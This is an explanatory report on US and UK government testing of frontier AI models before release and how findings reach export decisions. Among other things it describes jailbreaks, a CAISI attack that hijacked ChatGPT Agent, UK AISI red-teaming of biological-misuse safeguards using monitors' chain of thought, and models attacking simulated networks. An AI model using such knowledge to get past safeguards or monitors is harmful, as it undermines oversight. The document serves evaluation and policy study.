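# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, and how the findings reach export decisions

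## Government testers of frontier models, and the basic terms

Frontier AI models are AI systems at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Public bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom test these models, usually before their developers release them to the public, and mostly under voluntary agreements with the developers. Both countries founded testing institutes in 2023, and the American institute signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024.

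Government evaluators who test a model before release can learn a good deal about what it can do and, with less certainty, how well its safeguards hold. None of the bodies that do the testing can stop a release, so a government that wants to intervene has to use some other power. The US Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models over a reported way to bypass their safeguards. It lifted the restriction 18 days later.

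### The terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic announced in spring 2026, was one. A safeguard is any protection that stops harmful use of a model. The most basic safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to find a flaw in web-server software and write code that exploits it. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If the model began to write the exploit code, the classifier could cut it off partway.

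A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. For example, a model might write an exploit when the user claims to own the server, but still refuse other forbidden requests that come with the same claim. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. For example, pasting the same block of text before any request for attack code might get an answer every time. News that testers have "jailbroken" a model could mean either, but a universal jailbreak is much more alarming. Red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team might spend days rewording a request for an exploit, or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces, until the model complies.

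A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators might give the unguarded model a practice server with a known flaw and record whether it breaks in. Some of these tests involve people. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has had novices and computer science undergraduates use AI on potentially harmful tasks to measure how much it helps them, an effect evaluators call capability gain, or uplift. A safeguard evaluation tests how well the protections stop harmful use. Evaluators might give a red team the model exactly as customers will get it and time how long the first successful jailbreak takes.

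A government needs both the capability result and the safeguard result. Weak safeguards are a small problem if the model cannot write a working exploit, and a model that writes excellent exploits may still be tolerable if its safeguards hold. The safeguard result also goes out of date more easily, since someone may find a way around the safeguards days after a test found none. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* counts new methods of circumventing safeguards among the outside developments that can give users new capabilities after the developer has finished its work.

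### The American testers

CAISI is the Commerce Department's testing centre and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its October 2023 executive order on AI. The institute announced its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024, in the NIST release *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

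In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and set out the centre's new role. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Abroad, it represents the United States in opposing regulation that the U.S. government considers burdensome.

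The centre was renamed a second time in autumn 2026. In September Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), very probably because of Trump's order. The tasks on the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word Lutnick's tasks of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

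The centre's names have therefore changed more than its work. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* likewise concludes that the rhetoric shifted with the first renaming, but the centre went on evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It is a small office, running on 10 million dollars a year according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the same month, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements, and according to Tom's Hardware every major American frontier developer now took part.

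CAISI draws on expertise outside its own staff through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group it convenes and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group on 20 November 2024. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health, which supplied the medical expertise.

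The members develop tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. This work covers nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as CAISI's usual three subjects. By May 2026 more than ten agencies had people on the taskforce. The Biden administration created TRAINS two months before it left office, so the centre's turn towards national security was under way before Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name.

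The NSA, the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has been part of TRAINS from the start. Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) has also made the NSA's director responsible for deciding, using a classified benchmark, which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can decline to hand over a model, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the agency need not tell them the result.

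On paper, CAISI leads the unclassified testing and the NSA leads the classified testing, but the division is less strict in practice. CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's own tests.

### The British tester

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the creation of the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to Eastern Eye, critics at the time expected it to slow innovation or duplicate companies' existing work. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better fitted its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The British change came four months before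 the American one and made the same shift from "safety" towards security, but without Lutnick's attack on regulation.

According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on 22 July 2026 and moved the institute from there to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a broader programme than CAISI. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before and after release. Its separate research areas include cyber misuse (how much AI systems can help with attacks) and safeguards (how well current protections prevent misuse). It also studies whether models behave as their developers intend, whether people could keep control of them if they did not, and how AI might influence people's views. Lutnick's brief for CAISI does not include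 these last three subjects and limits the centre's capability tests to "demonstrable risks".

UK AISI does not limit its testing to companies that have signed up. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said he had instructed it to test models wherever they come from, open or closed, and to share the results with allies but not with the public.

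### Who can stop a release

| Body | Where it sits | Capabilities | Safeguards | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NIST, Commerce Department | Yes: cyber, biological, chemical | Outside the 2025 task list, but the 2024 agreements include research on mitigations | None |
| TRAINS | Interagency, under CAISI's chair | Yes, jointly | Joint red-teaming | None |
| NSA | Defense Department | Cyber only, classified | No task under the order | None; decides which models are "covered" |
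| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Yes | Yes, a standing research area | None |
| BIS | Commerce Department | Not a tester | Not a tester | Can restrict exports |

UK AISI has been open about its lack of power from early on. According to the British technology trade association techUK (2024), the institute describes itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight" and is not a regulator, so developers decide whether to release their models. The institute also warns against treating its tests as "government safety certificates", because it never endorses the safety of a particular model. It gives governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene.

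The American testers are in the same position. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers, and as of May 2026 Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would establish the centre permanently in law. A developer may still release a model that the NSA has designated, because section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for any mandatory licence or preclearance. The designation does look more like an official verdict, and Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in Breaking Defense that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind it.

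The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls on civilian items and on dual-use items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It does not test models. BIS can require a company to get a licence before exporting these items, and exporting without a required licence is illegal. A developer can leave its agreement with CAISI, but it remains subject to BIS's export controls.

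News reports often blur CAISI and BIS, because both belong to the Commerce Department and reporters tend to name the department. Tom's Hardware, for instance, reported in May 2026 that the five major laboratories now gave "the Commerce Department", meaning CAISI, early access to unreleased systems. News that the Commerce Department had restricted two Anthropic models followed in June. The way Lutnick set up CAISI does not imply that the testers imposed that restriction, or that signing up for tests exposed Anthropic to it, though readers might suppose either when reports name only the department. His 2025 statement lists BIS among the bureaus with which CAISI would regularly "collaborate and coordinate", so findings can pass between them, but it gives CAISI no say in BIS's decisions and does not oblige BIS to act on a test. Executive Order 14409 brings in the Commerce Secretary only through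 the director of NIST and never mentions BIS.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the turn to cyber

Until spring 2026, CAISI listed cyber capability, biological weapons and chemical weapons as three equal concerns, and the Trump administration preferred to leave developers alone. Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on the day he took office. That approach changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026), Anthropic judged the model so good at finding critical software vulnerabilities that it withheld the model from the public and gave it only to a group of American companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) described an Anthropic model, evidently Mythos, that could also work out how to exploit the flaws, which shortens the time an attacker needs. Anthropic said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities.

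The ability to find vulnerabilities is hard to regulate because defenders want it as much as attackers do. A hospital or a bank has to find a vulnerability before it can patch it, and whoever gets the model first has a head start. This explains the interest in staged release, which gives defenders access before the public, and in giving governments access even earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the approach of Executive Order 14409 to the treatment of sensors, lasers and avionics under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls for arms and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already deals with goods of this kind.

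On 4 May 2026, reports appeared that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release, prompted by Mythos. CAISI announced its new agreements the next day. American media were also reporting that the NSA had obtained Mythos and was testing it. Trump signed the order on 2 June, but the review in it was voluntary.

Mythos appears to have prompted the change, but it was probably not the only cause. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) says only that the model "seems" to have been the trigger, and the order names no model. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had also left in March, and ABC Color reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had taken a leading part in AI policy. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already given CAISI the lead on national security assessments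 of models, so the testing would probably have grown even without Mythos.

The model's influence is clearest in the order's scope, because the NSA's threshold concerns only cyber capability. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but had only modest hacking ability would not be a covered frontier model, and testing it before release would fall to CAISI and UK AISI under their own agreements.

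## What access government evaluators get before release

CAISI and UK AISI can test unreleased models because developers agree to share them, and what the evaluators can find out depends on the access they get. They might receive the version customers will use or one with its protections removed, and they might have it for less than a week or for several months. Little public information is available on these points for CAISI's agreements, and somewhat more is available for UK AISI's work.

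### CAISI's agreements with five developers

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release and keep assessing them afterward, and they support classified testing. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators don't first have to get past a model's refusals.

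The word "frequently" in these statements leaves open how often CAISI has had to test a model with its safeguards in place. An agreement that supports classified testing is not evidence that a classified test has taken place. CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations appears to cover work both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by developer or stage.

NIST has also not said how long evaluators keep a model, how far ahead of release they get it, or whether a developer may withhold a particular model. Nor has it said whether CAISI can retrain a model, inspect its weights (the numbers it learns in training), or ask what data it was trained on. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing. The government does have access before release, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release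 access to AI models* reports, but developers grant it voluntarily and outsiders cannot read the terms.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and other software for its user. CAISI's team used it to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. The team found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The early access seems to have helped mainly after release, when the team already understood the architecture.

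UK AISI got a good deal more from OpenAI. From May 2025 it attacked the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the work continued through both releases that summer. OpenAI gave the institute:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse;
- "helpful-only" models, which lack certain guardrails;
- the chain of thought (the written-out reasoning) of the monitor models that watch for dangerous requests;
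- the option of having individual protections switched off, along with the system that bans suspicious accounts.

The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. A red team that can read the monitor's reasoning will find weaknesses much faster than one that has to guess. But real attackers have none of these resources, and OpenAI itself notes that a malicious user would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures the institute found. A jailbreak from this kind of test therefore shows that a weakness exists, but gives little indication of how soon a criminal would find it.

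Anthropic's arrangements look similar. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access at various stages of a model's development. The AI Security Institute confirms that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. All of these accounts come from the participants, who had reason to present the collaborations favorably. They also date from September 2025, so CAISI's access may have changed under the renegotiated agreements.

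### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

The missing terms matter because the same test can support a strong conclusion under one kind of access and almost none under another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. It divides model access into black-box (the tester sees only inputs and outputs), grey-box (the tester sees or changes some of the internals) and white-box (the tester has full access to the internals). The table splits the paper's black-box category by whether the safeguards have been removed, because removing them changes what a tester can conclude.

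| Access | What the tester can do | What the results support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only, safeguards on | Prompt the model as a customer would | Whether particular attacks get past the safeguards | What the model could do without them |
| Queries only, safeguards off | Prompt a helpful-only version, switch off classifiers | A much better estimate of capability | Abilities that the tester's prompts failed to bring out |
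| Fine-tuning and some internals | Train the model further, read the probabilities behind its answers | A firmer upper limit on capability | Behaviour that shows only in the full internals |
| Full internals | Read and alter the model's internal states, inspect its classifiers directly | The most accurate risk estimate | Whatever the tester lacked the time or information to look for |

If a guarded model refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns something about the safeguards but not whether the model could have written it. A failure is more informative when the tester has a helpful-only model with the classifiers switched off. Even then, a failure proves less than a success, because a better prompt might have worked.

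Testers can miss rare behaviour even with the safeguards off. If a model produces a working exploit in one answer out of a thousand, a tester who collects 100 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing one (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would almost certainly get one. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each possible next token has a probability. A tester with grey-box access can read these probabilities and work out how likely a specific dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear.

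Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A tester might train a model on solved hacking exercises and then test its hacking ability again. If the score rises sharply, the model probably already had most of the ability, and ordinary prompting had missed it. If the score hardly changes after a serious attempt, the tester can set a firmer upper limit on what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues consider this especially valuable for models that will be open to fine-tuning by customers, who could undo the refusal training.

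White-box access covers the model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it works) and its gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Gradients let a tester search for attacks systematically, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. Activations let a tester look for internal patterns, such as those that accompany lying. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals exposed dangerous behaviour that prompting had missed. A developer can offer many of these tools without handing over the weights, either on its own premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers. A government that does not hold a model's weights may therefore still be able to test the model in depth.

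Information can matter as much as access. A tester who knows the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) can better judge whether a refusal comes from those instructions or from a lack of ability. Testers can also compare their findings with the developer's internal test results, and even a brief disclosure about those results can help. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Full transcripts would let a tester check such an assurance, though they might contain dangerous details about pathogens or weak safeguards.

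Time is often the tightest limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They have to rely on existing tests and cannot repeat the ones that went wrong. A longer window causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so the version that testers examined may differ from the one that customers get.

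Giving testers more access carries risks. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers learns what an attacker would want to know. Evaluators who work with several companies may accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details could also become targets. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything a tester opens. They favour wider access, but accept that some of the privacy-preserving tools they recommend are still too slow and cumbersome for large-scale use.

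They also suggest matching access to the stakes. Queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a much more capable model would justify full access to its internals and comprehensive information. CAISI's only publicly known access is to query models with their safeguards reduced or off. This is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but it provides weaker evidence that a model is not. In its 2025 work with OpenAI, UK AISI had deeper access to the safeguards than to the model. It could read the monitors' reasoning and have parts of the system disabled, but OpenAI's account mentions neither fine-tuning nor activations. UK AISI's judgement of the safeguards was therefore probably better supported than any judgement that the model lacked a hidden ability.

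### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

The June 2026 order created a second way for the US government to get access to unreleased models, this one for cyber capability. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to set it up. The Department of War acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

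Section 3(a) requires the three departments to build the classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision but must consult officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the director of CISA. NIST, CAISI's parent body, is not on that list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it.

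Under section 3(b), which is voluntary, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need covered models, but it sets no criteria for choosing partners.

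Under section 3(b)(ii), the 30-day window for early access runs back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The section doesn't tie any date to public release. The Congressional Research Service describes this correctly, but many accounts do not. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes early access "for 30 days prior to publication", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews before models go to the public.

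Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The common misreading ties the government's window to public release, so the window would open on 1 November at the earliest, a month after the banks got the model. Under the actual text, it could open on 1 September. On the misreading, the window would never have opened for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about 150 organisations in cyber defence while holding back general release, even though the order is aimed mainly at such models.

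The order caps the access window at 30 calendar days and sets no minimum. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days if there are no holidays, so a developer that grants the whole window roughly meets the European code's minimum, and one that grants half of it falls well short. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump publicly rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, said the shorter period would let American laboratories take part without delaying releases. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, however, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, tell developers to allow for the window in their schedules and warn customers of possible delays.

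The order does not define "access". It could mean only querying the model with its safeguards on, or full use of its internals. The agencies were supposed to work out such details in the voluntary framework. The administration finalised that framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It also warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or the review is too short to find the risks.

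The disclaimer of licensing power in section 3(c) applies only to what is "in this section". Officials cannot use section 3 to require a licence, but the disclaimer does not rule out licence requirements under other laws, and section 5 preserves the authority those laws already give departments. The disclaimer therefore does not affect the Commerce Department's export controls, which rest on such laws.

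The order has no penalty for companies that decline to take part, but Levi and colleagues think those companies could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

### The request that American agencies test first

UK AISI's access depends on the same developers, nearly all of them American, and in September 2026 the White House tried to influence when they granted it. Access first became a problem with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only and did not give to UK AISI. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

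Politico then reported, on 24 September, that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official, who justified the request by saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That same week, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations arguing for UK AISI to take a leading role in AI safety.

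The request concerned the order of testing. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI "won't be granted access" to the companies' new models, but the Politico report behind that article describes a wait until the American tests were done. If the American review takes the whole period before release, however, that wait would leave UK AISI without access until customers get the model.

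It is unclear how far the developers complied. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Mint writes that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request", but Anthropic's explanation was that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. That restriction would have excluded UK AISI whether or not anyone in the White House had asked. The companies had some reason to take an informal request seriously, because Washington had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models three months earlier.

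UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a letter its director, Henry de Zoete, sent to a parliamentary committee in September. In the same letter, he acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's latest model. The Astra test does not necessarily contradict the American official's claim of a consistent policy. American agencies may have finished with the model before the British started, in which case the rule worked as described, or OpenAI may have shared Astra before the White House made its request. None of the reports gives the order in which the two governments tested the model.

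Delayed access matters most for safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testers can still find problems after launch, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. The weekly cycle of attacks and repairs that UK AISI ran with OpenAI in 2025 depended on starting early.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This rests on one newspaper's reporting, and neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions. It is unclear whether American agencies will still go first in practice, or whether UK AISI will now get Mythos 5.1. If the report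 is right, the institute's access again depends on the developer's consent, as it did before the request.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Commission can require developers to give it access to their models. Since August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

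A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for not complying. CAISI, the NSA and UK AISI have no comparable power.

The Commission's power to evaluate models applies to those on the EU market, so an evaluation will normally begin after customers already have the model. The power would probably not cover a model such as Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offers it only to American organisations. Before release, Europe relies on the code of practice, under which signatories give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code doesn't spell out what "appropriate" means in practice, and suggest that it could mean anything from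 black-box queries with minimal information to full white-box access, depending on the model.

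## Capability tests: question sets, simulated attacks and comparisons between models

How testers design and run a capability test affects the score, so two competent teams can get quite different numbers for the same model. Testers pick the tasks, give the model tools and a budget, decide which safeguards stay on, run each task several times, score the attempts, and compare the result with people or other models. The NSA's benchmark is classified, but CAISI and UK AISI have published enough about their own tests to show how much each choice matters.

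### How the set-up changes the score

The simplest tests are question sets. GPQA, for instance, has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require graduate-level knowledge, and software can mark the answers. Question sets cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but they mostly measure what a model knows. To see what it can do, testers give it agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many steps. In a capture-the-flag challenge, it has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In a cyber range, it attacks a whole simulated network.

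Testers also choose between public and private tasks. A public task or its solution may have been in a model's training data, and a developer can report only the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) on which its model does well. In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results that put its V4 Pro model about level with two American models from two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and found that it performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to get this result.

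For agentic tasks, the model also needs a scaffold, the software that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. CAISI uses a standard one from Inspect, an open-source testing framework that UK AISI released. A better scaffold or prompt can raise the score. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. That prompt only tells the model to set out an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model.

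The budget is usually a cap on tokens. UK AISI allows up to 50 million per attempt on its harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million in its cyber ranges. CAISI allows 1 million weighted tokens on its own capture-the-flag benchmark, counting output in full, new input at 23 per cent and total input at 2 per cent. This gives little weight to repeated input, which is most of what an agent reads because it typically rereads its earlier work at every step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and takes in 10 million altogether uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens, about half its allowance. The two institutes' budgets are therefore closer than they look, though still hard to compare. Raising the cap affects individual scores, and UK AISI found that it also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

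Testers can remove some safeguards and leave others. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used American comparison models with their system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. It left each model's refusal training in place, so refusals may still have lowered some scores. For the report's safeguard tests, CAISI switched these safeguards back on to match what the public gets.

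Benchmarks that give partial credit can make a weak result look respectable. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for each stage reached towards a working exploit. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, but it did not reach the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20.

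Testers also compare models to see whether an ability is special to one of them, which is why Anthropic retested a finding of Amazon's on other models in 2026. CAISI combines many benchmarks into one comparison using item response theory, a method from exam marking, with the models as students and the tasks as questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty δ, then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

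CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

This method assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model, which is only roughly true. In the GLM-5.2 report, Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57 per cent to 41 on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 led by 71 to 66 on CAISI's capture-the-flag benchmark. Only the second gap is small enough to be due to chance. A single cyber score would hide that Mythos Preview's advantage was in writing exploits.

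### UK AISI's cyber ranges

UK AISI has tracked cyber capability since 2023, and its older tests soon became too easy. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level attempts.

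Small differences in scores on these tasks mean little. A few weeks later, UK AISI gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview's own figure had dropped by more than four points since the earlier publication, which is more than GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead.

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence across a network. UK AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether models can do this. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover. The model starts with access to the network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

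Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed a different range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary IT, so UK AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this was the first model to solve both ranges, and that the institute was already building harder ones with active defences.

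The hardest range so far is Zero Energy. UK AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. This network is much better protected than the one in The Last Ones, including by software that watches individual computers for attacks, and the designers planted no route for an attacker to find. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

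UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity test. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two had done so with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an infrastructure fault cut one more short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* is for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

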